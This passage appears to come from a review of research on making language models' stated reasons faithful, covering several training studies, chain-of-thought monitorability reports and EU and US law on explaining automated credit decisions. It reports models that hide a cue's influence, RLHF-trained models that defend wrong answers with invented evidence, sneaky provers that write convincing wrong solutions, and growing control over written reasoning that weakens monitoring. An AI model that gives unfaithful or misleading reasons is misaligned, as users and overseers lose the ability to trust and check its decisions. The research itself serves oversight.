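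Mayne and colleagues, whose NSG measures how much explanations help an observer predict a model, proposed simulatability as a goal for training. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models' chains of thought in this way. In one of their examples, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The prompt ends with a cue, a remark that the user thinks the answer is no. Training then takes five steps:

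1. The researchers pair the question with a counterfactual, in this case the same question without the cue.
2. The model answers both versions. It says no with the cue and yes without it.
3. Another language model, the simulator, reads the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the second.
4. If the simulator is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to admit the cue's influence. It makes up to ten attempts, until the simulator gets the answer right.
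5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the last step minimises

*L* = −*R* · log *p*(good) − 0.4 · *R* · log(1 − *p*(bad))

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to a piece of reasoning and its answer. The weight *R* depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

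Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but reasoned that eating the doughnut was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge such behaviour unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. It still answered no. The reward discourages a model from hiding that it followed a cue, but not from following it. A clinician who read such an admission would know that the assistant was repeating her own opinion.

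Hase and Potts scored how well the simulator could tell when a cue had decided the answer:

G-mean = √(recall · specificity)

*Recall* is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and *specificity* is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. If recall is 50 percent and specificity is 98 percent, the score is √(0.50 · 0.98), or 70 percent. A model that attributed every answer to the cue would have a specificity of zero, and therefore a score of zero.

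Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, recall rose from 12 to 87 percent, while the simulator wrongly attributed the answer to the cue in fewer than 3 percent of cases where the cue had no influence. A simulator given only the answers did about as well after training as before, so the gain came from the reasoning text.

Asking models for faithful reasoning was less effective than training them. One prompt described the whole test to Qwen3 235B and asked it to write reasoning that would pass. This helped, but training scored 25 points higher than the best prompt. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting made little difference.

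The rewriting step also made training faster. With it, gpt-oss-120b reached a score of 78 percent in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, whereas rewriting left it at 133, which an operator with little time would prefer. Longer reasoning was probably more likely to mention the cue, so training rewarded length as well as candour.

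### Revising the explanation

*FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores an explanation by contradicting it and checking whether the model's prediction changes. It then repeatedly revises both the explanation and the prompt used to generate it to raise this score. In the clinic example, a tester would tell the assistant that the man's pain does not come on when he climbs stairs. The recommendation would stay the same, so the explanation about the stairs would score badly. An explanation that cited his age would score well, because contradicting it would change the recommendation.

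Chuang and colleagues report consistent improvements on three datasets with several models. They also found that the explanations became more similar to reasons written by people, which is evidence that they are plausible but not that they are faithful. An explanation might also score well by restating the conclusion. If the assistant wrote "His heart may be diseased", contradicting it would probably change the recommendation, but the clinician would not learn why the assistant suspected heart disease. Repeated revision could favour such sentences because it keeps the explanation that scores highest.

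### Do the gains carry over?

An assistant will encounter influences that its developers never included in its training. The table shows how far the gains that Cheah and colleagues got from reinforcement learning carried over. Each cell gives the phi correlation before and after training. The new datasets cover common sense and general knowledge.

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
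|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Opinions, same datasets | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.058 → 0.607 |
| Opinions | Opinions, new datasets | 0.012 → 0.246 | 0.048 → 0.691 |
| Opinions | Inserted words, same datasets | 0.048 → 0.178 | 0.210 → 0.208 |
| Inserted words | Inserted words, same datasets | 0.048 → 0.536 | 0.210 → 0.404 |
| Inserted words | Inserted words, new datasets | −0.073 → 0.070 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
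| Inserted words | Opinions, same datasets | 0.038 → 0.057 | 0.058 → 0.069 |

When models learned to admit that an opinion had influenced them, this carried over to new datasets, strongly for Qwen and weakly for Llama. Learning to mention influential words hardly carried over. The shortcut described above may explain the difference, because on any subject a model can check whether it agrees with the teacher, but it has no similar way to tell which random word mattered.

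Training on one kind of addition transferred little to the other. The exception was Llama, which got somewhat better at mentioning influential random words after training on opinions. The paper's text reverses this result, describing it as transfer from random words to opinions, and treats it as suggestive evidence that the model learned an abstract rule linking an addition's influence to whether the model mentions it. The paper's table shows almost no transfer from random words to opinions, so the table doesn't support this argument.

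In Hase and Potts's study, the effects of training on cues carried over further. gpt-oss-120b scored 81 percent on cues it had not seen in training. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, trained on general exam questions with cues, improved by 28 to 47 points on three new datasets, including one of medical exam questions. Larger models also learned more. On unseen cues, training raised Qwen3 4B from 35 to 61 percent and Qwen3 235B from 35 to 70 percent.

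But the training worked poorly for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment that marks an option as incorrect. Qwen3 235B's score rose from 34 to 72 percent for cues in favour of an answer but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues against one, even though the training included both kinds. In the clinic, a colleague's note of "probably not his heart" would be a cue against an answer.

Hase and Potts also trained models on generic counterfactuals, such as a question that asks about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, or about the least instead of the most. These are closer to what a clinician has to predict when the next patient comes in. Simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and it did not rise at all on general exam questions. On two of the four main datasets, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its reasoning became more informative.

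A cue is probably easier because a model can admit its influence in one stock sentence, whereas predicting the answer to a related question requires reasoning that applies to both questions. The models could rewrite nearly all of their failed reasoning about cues, but only 70 to 80 percent of their failed reasoning about generic questions. Training on either task did not improve performance on the other, so an assistant trained to admit when a doctor's opinion had swayed it would not necessarily start to mention a patient's age.

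Both teams also tested faithfulness with much the same measure they had used as the reward. Cheah and colleagues did not ask people to rate the explanations, and Hase and Potts used language models as readers, so it isn't clear how much either kind of training would help a clinician.

### Training a solver against a weaker checker

Rewarding only correct answers can make the reasoning unreadable. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, with correctness as the only goal. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right, and they were slower and less accurate with solutions written after this training than with those written before it.

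To keep solutions readable, the researchers trained two models against each other in a *prover-verifier game*. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, estimates whether they are correct. Depending on its prompt, the prover tries to write either a correct solution (the helpful role) or a wrong one (the sneaky role), and in both roles it tries to get the verifier to accept the solution.

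Each round begins by training a verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier. If the verifier gives a solution an above-average score, the prover gains that score when the solution's correctness matches the prover's role, and loses the same amount when it doesn't. If the score is below average, the prover loses one point.

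The sneaky role is meant to stop the prover from winning by exploiting the verifier's blind spots. The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions which tricks fooled the last one. In separate tests, the researchers trained new provers to fool each verifier, including some rewarded for any solution the verifier accepted. Verifiers from later rounds were harder to fool, and so were larger ones.

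Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and far more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest avoiding it by separating the model's chain of thought from the solution it shows to the reader.

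Solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, which is encouraging because training against people would be slow and expensive. But the verifier's size matters. The method worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have helped in these two cases.

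People also became worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Late in training, a typical error was a slight mistake in translating the problem into an equation, surrounded by sound steps. One network plays both roles, so training it to write clearly in this way may also train it to write convincing wrong solutions.

In the later paper *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, legibility scores also fell after training only for correct answers. A language model assigned those scores, so they are weaker evidence than the judgments of people under time pressure.

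### Why a readable solution may not be a faithful one

Kirchner and colleagues accept that a legible solution may not show how the model reasoned, and argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high.

This method makes sense for school maths, where a sound derivation is enough to establish the answer even if the model got there another way. It works less well in the clinic. Suppose the developers trained the assistant against a small verifier with some knowledge of cardiology. For a referral that turned out to be right, the verifier would probably score the sentence about the stairs higher than "mainly because he is 58". The higher reward would then push the assistant towards the unfaithful explanation. The method also requires problems with known answers, and for many referrals nobody learns what the right decision would have been.

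Developers could reward both properties by using the counterfactual tests and the verifier together. The assistant would then have to mention the man's age and explain why it matters given his symptoms. None of these studies combined them.

### Human approval as the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on people's ratings, can reward a false reason that sounds right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects people's judgment. They trained small models (about 7 billion parameters) to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. For the passages, they used two reward models trained on people's ratings. For the programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

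They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, paying more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. The table shows the results. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted is based only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
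|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments for an answer | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

People approved of more of the models' outputs, although the answers hardly became more correct. With the first reward, people's judgments of the answers became less accurate than coin tosses. The models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

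These models are very old now, and people had only three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. That is too little time to read them properly, so they had to depend heavily on the model's argument. A reader with an hour would have caught more errors. But the clinician also has only a few minutes, and the patient's record may be longer than the passages.

The choice of reward may matter more than whether people are involved. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for convincing a substitute for human judgment, without checking whether the model's answers were right. Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded the model for convincing a verifier, but they checked its answers for correctness and trained the verifier on attempts to fool it. People found the resulting solutions easier to judge, but the two studies' tasks differed enough that the comparison is only suggestive.

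### What developers report about reasoning text

Training can also change reasoning text unintentionally. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs, but that researchers worry this advantage may not last as training methods, data and scale change.

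OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives grounds for that worry. It examined how well models reason without writing out their steps, and how much they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training reasoned better without written steps, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect indicators, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

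OpenAI also tries not to score the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In a separate disclosure, it reported that it had accidentally scored the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that their reasoning revealed less as a result, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough such pressure would make the reasoning less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepted the evidence. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

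OpenAI's policy is hard to reconcile with the method of Hase and Potts, which trains the chain of thought directly. Their method rewards admissions over pleasant-sounding text, so it may do less harm, but their cue experiments don't show what long training would do to the rest of the reasoning. A more cautious developer could leave the chain of thought alone and train only the explanation that the operator sees. The method of Cheah and colleagues already allows this, because it trains explanations written after the answer. But the same network writes both texts, so training on one can change the other, and the developer would have to keep testing the chain of thought as well.

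## What does the law require of an AI system's stated reasons?

A clinician who doubts the assistant's reason can re-examine the patient, but a rejected loan applicant usually has only the lender's letter to go on. The European Union and the United States both entitle people to reasons for some decisions, but their rules differ on whether the recipient must be able to understand the reason and whether it must be the real one.

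In an invented case, a woman applies to borrow 15,000 euros or dollars for a car. A language model reads and decides the lender's applications, and no employee checks its decisions. She receives a letter that reads: "We have declined your application because your income is too low for the amount you want to borrow." The stated reason is clear, and her income is modest.

When testers later run her application 100 times, the model refuses it 98 times. With a much higher income, it still refuses 96 times. With her original income but three years at her current address instead of five months, it refuses only 5 times. The letter is unfaithful because it names a factor that had little effect on the decision. She may well apply for a smaller loan and be refused again, when she would have done better to wait.

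The table shows how four rules would treat her letter. "Probably" marks an inference from wording that does not settle the point.

| Rule | Who receives the reason | Must they be able to understand it? | Must it be the real reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The applicant | Yes | Yes |
| US Regulation B | The applicant | Only in part | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant | Yes | Probably |
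| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The lender and its staff | Yes | Probably, if they use it to interpret the output |

### A refused phone contract in Austria

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

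A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment put her credit standing too low, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was actually good. What she could learn about her credit therefore did not explain the refusal. The IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, reports that an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The parties still disagreed about what the company had to tell her, and a court in Vienna referred the question to the Court of Justice.

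The Court held that she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. The words "actually applied" mean that a clear but generic account of credit scoring is not enough. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough either, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company might instead give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

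A company can't avoid the duty just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an in camera (private) procedure.

The letter about income fails this standard because it gives income as the reason for the refusal, although changing the woman's income made almost no difference. The lender could object that income was part of the procedure because it was an input to the model, but that does not make it the reason for the refusal. The Court also wanted explanations to let people challenge decisions. This letter would lead the woman to send in payslips, when she should be asking why five months at an address counts so heavily against her.

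The Court did not require a person to write the explanation, so a language model's self-explanation could probably satisfy the rule if it were true. Suppose the model had written, "With three years at your current address, we would have approved your application." The lender could check this by rerunning her application with three years entered, as the testers did. It could also rerun it with one year and with two, because "three years" would mislead her if eighteen months were enough. The lender would have to keep the application, the prompt and the exact version of the model for these checks, since an updated model might decide differently. A general faithfulness score would be weaker evidence, because published tests often give conflicting results and an average doesn't establish the reason for one refusal.

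The right is strongest for decisions a machine makes alone. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score itself counts as such a decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore might not escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever an outside agency's score suggests. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

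### US credit law and the reason that counted

If the woman applies to an American lender, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle her to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot simply write that she failed its internal standards or scored too low. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

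The regulation's sample form for refusals lists "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and "Length of residence" as reasons. Both are easy to read, but only the second would be true of her application. The lender breaks the rule by choosing the first, even though the regulator wrote the phrase.

Regulation B requires less than the Court of Justice does to help applicants understand a decision, so an explanation that satisfies the American rule could fall short of the Court's standard. Under the commentary, a lender must disclose the real factor that counted against an applicant, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, but need not describe how or why it counted. "Length of residence" is therefore enough, although it doesn't tell the woman how long she would have to wait.

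The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied this to models so opaque that the lender cannot identify the reasons, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *CFPB Circular 2022-03*. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI may not pick a reason from the sample form when none of the listed reasons is accurate or specific enough.

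The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm WBK reports in *Federal Regulatory Developments* that the withdrawals included multiple items on credit denials based on AI or complex models, so the second circular was probably among them. The duty did not depend on either document. The CFPB had presented the first as a reminder of requirements already in the Act, and withdrawing it changed neither the Act nor Regulation B. The CFPB no longer has a published position against lenders that claim their models are too complicated to explain, but the wording of the rule still gives that claim little support.

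### Finding the principal reason

Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each factor and refuse applicants below a pass mark. The commentary lets a lender choose its reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, then reporting the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the woman gets 5 points for time at her address, against an average of 30, and 20 points for income, against an average of 24. The shortfalls are 25 and 4, so the lender has to report her time at the address.

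A language model doesn't award points as a scorecard does, and asking for its main reason may just produce the one that sounds most sensible for a loan. The lender could instead replace one factor at a time with a value typical of people who were narrowly approved, and count how often the decision changes. In the invented tests, the model approved the original application 2 times in 100, the version with a higher income 4 times, and the version with a longer stay at the address 95 times. These results would probably justify giving "Length of residence" as the principal reason, although the commentary's method was designed for scorecards and no official text cited here endorses the replacement method.

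The lender would also have to change factors in pairs, in case each of two factors, such as her short stay and a missed payment, was enough for a refusal on its own. Once the tests had identified the real factors, the model could write the letter from the results. That would be safer than having the model write an explanation first and checking only whether it sounded right.

### A right that applies but has no effect yet

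The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, a person can ask the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the AI system (here, the lender), for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a *high-risk* system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The National Law Review notes that Annex III of the Act lists most high-risk uses, including credit assessment.

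The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The assistant in the clinic would probably be in the second group if it counted as a medical device that needs outside certification.

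The final law postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. Article 86 has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives in the amended text. *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of European Commission slides circulated by the Council of the EU, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The slides were about the proposal, but the final law postpones the same sections, so the reasoning should still hold. If the lender refuses the woman before December 2027, she will have to rely on the GDPR.

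Some people may have to wait longer, because the amended Act covers systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly after it. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption applies to "operators" of older systems, a term that includes deployers, so a private lender that introduced its model in November 2027 and left it unchanged could argue that Article 86 never applied to it.

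### Whose reasons does Article 86 cover?

Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to be true. However, a factor that made no difference can hardly be one of "the main elements of the decision taken", so the letter about income would probably not comply.

The law's requirements are less certain when a person makes the final decision. The GDPR may not cover such decisions, and Article 86 will probably matter most for them because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Suppose a loan officer reads the model's sentence about income, agrees with it and refuses the loan. The officer's honest reason is the woman's income. The lender could tell her that, add that a model had recommended refusal, and argue that it had described both the decision and the model's role.

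But the officer might never have considered refusing her if the model had not counted her address against her. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. On that view, the lender should also have to disclose what led the model to recommend refusal. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a lender could hide a model's real criteria by having an employee sign each decision. BEUC advocates for consumers, though, and the wording of Article 86 could also support the narrower reading.

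### What the lender's staff must be able to understand

The AI Act also protects applicants indirectly, through duties to the people who use the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output.

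Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct, not each reason the model writes, so it doesn't directly forbid the sentence about income. The argument against that sentence is inferred from the article's purpose, since a lender that thinks income decided the refusal has misinterpreted the output. The instructions are also incorrect if the *provider*, the company that supplies the model, uses them to tell lenders that the written reasons show why the model refused someone, when often they don't. The provider could correctly warn instead that the reasons may not match the decision, but lenders would then need another way to interpret a refusal.

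A provider that wants to rely on self-explanations would need evidence from many applications. It could change income, debts, time at address and other factors in a few thousand realistic files, and report how often the written reasons named the changes that affected the decision and left out those that didn't. It should report these figures separately for narrow refusals, clear refusals and different groups of applicants, because a good average could hide a group whose letters usually give the wrong reason. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy, but doesn't specify whether this includes the accuracy of the system's explanations.

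Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. To oversee the model properly, a loan officer would need test results for applications similar to the woman's, or a way to change her file and run the model again. Checking the sentence about income against her file would not be enough, because her income is indeed modest.
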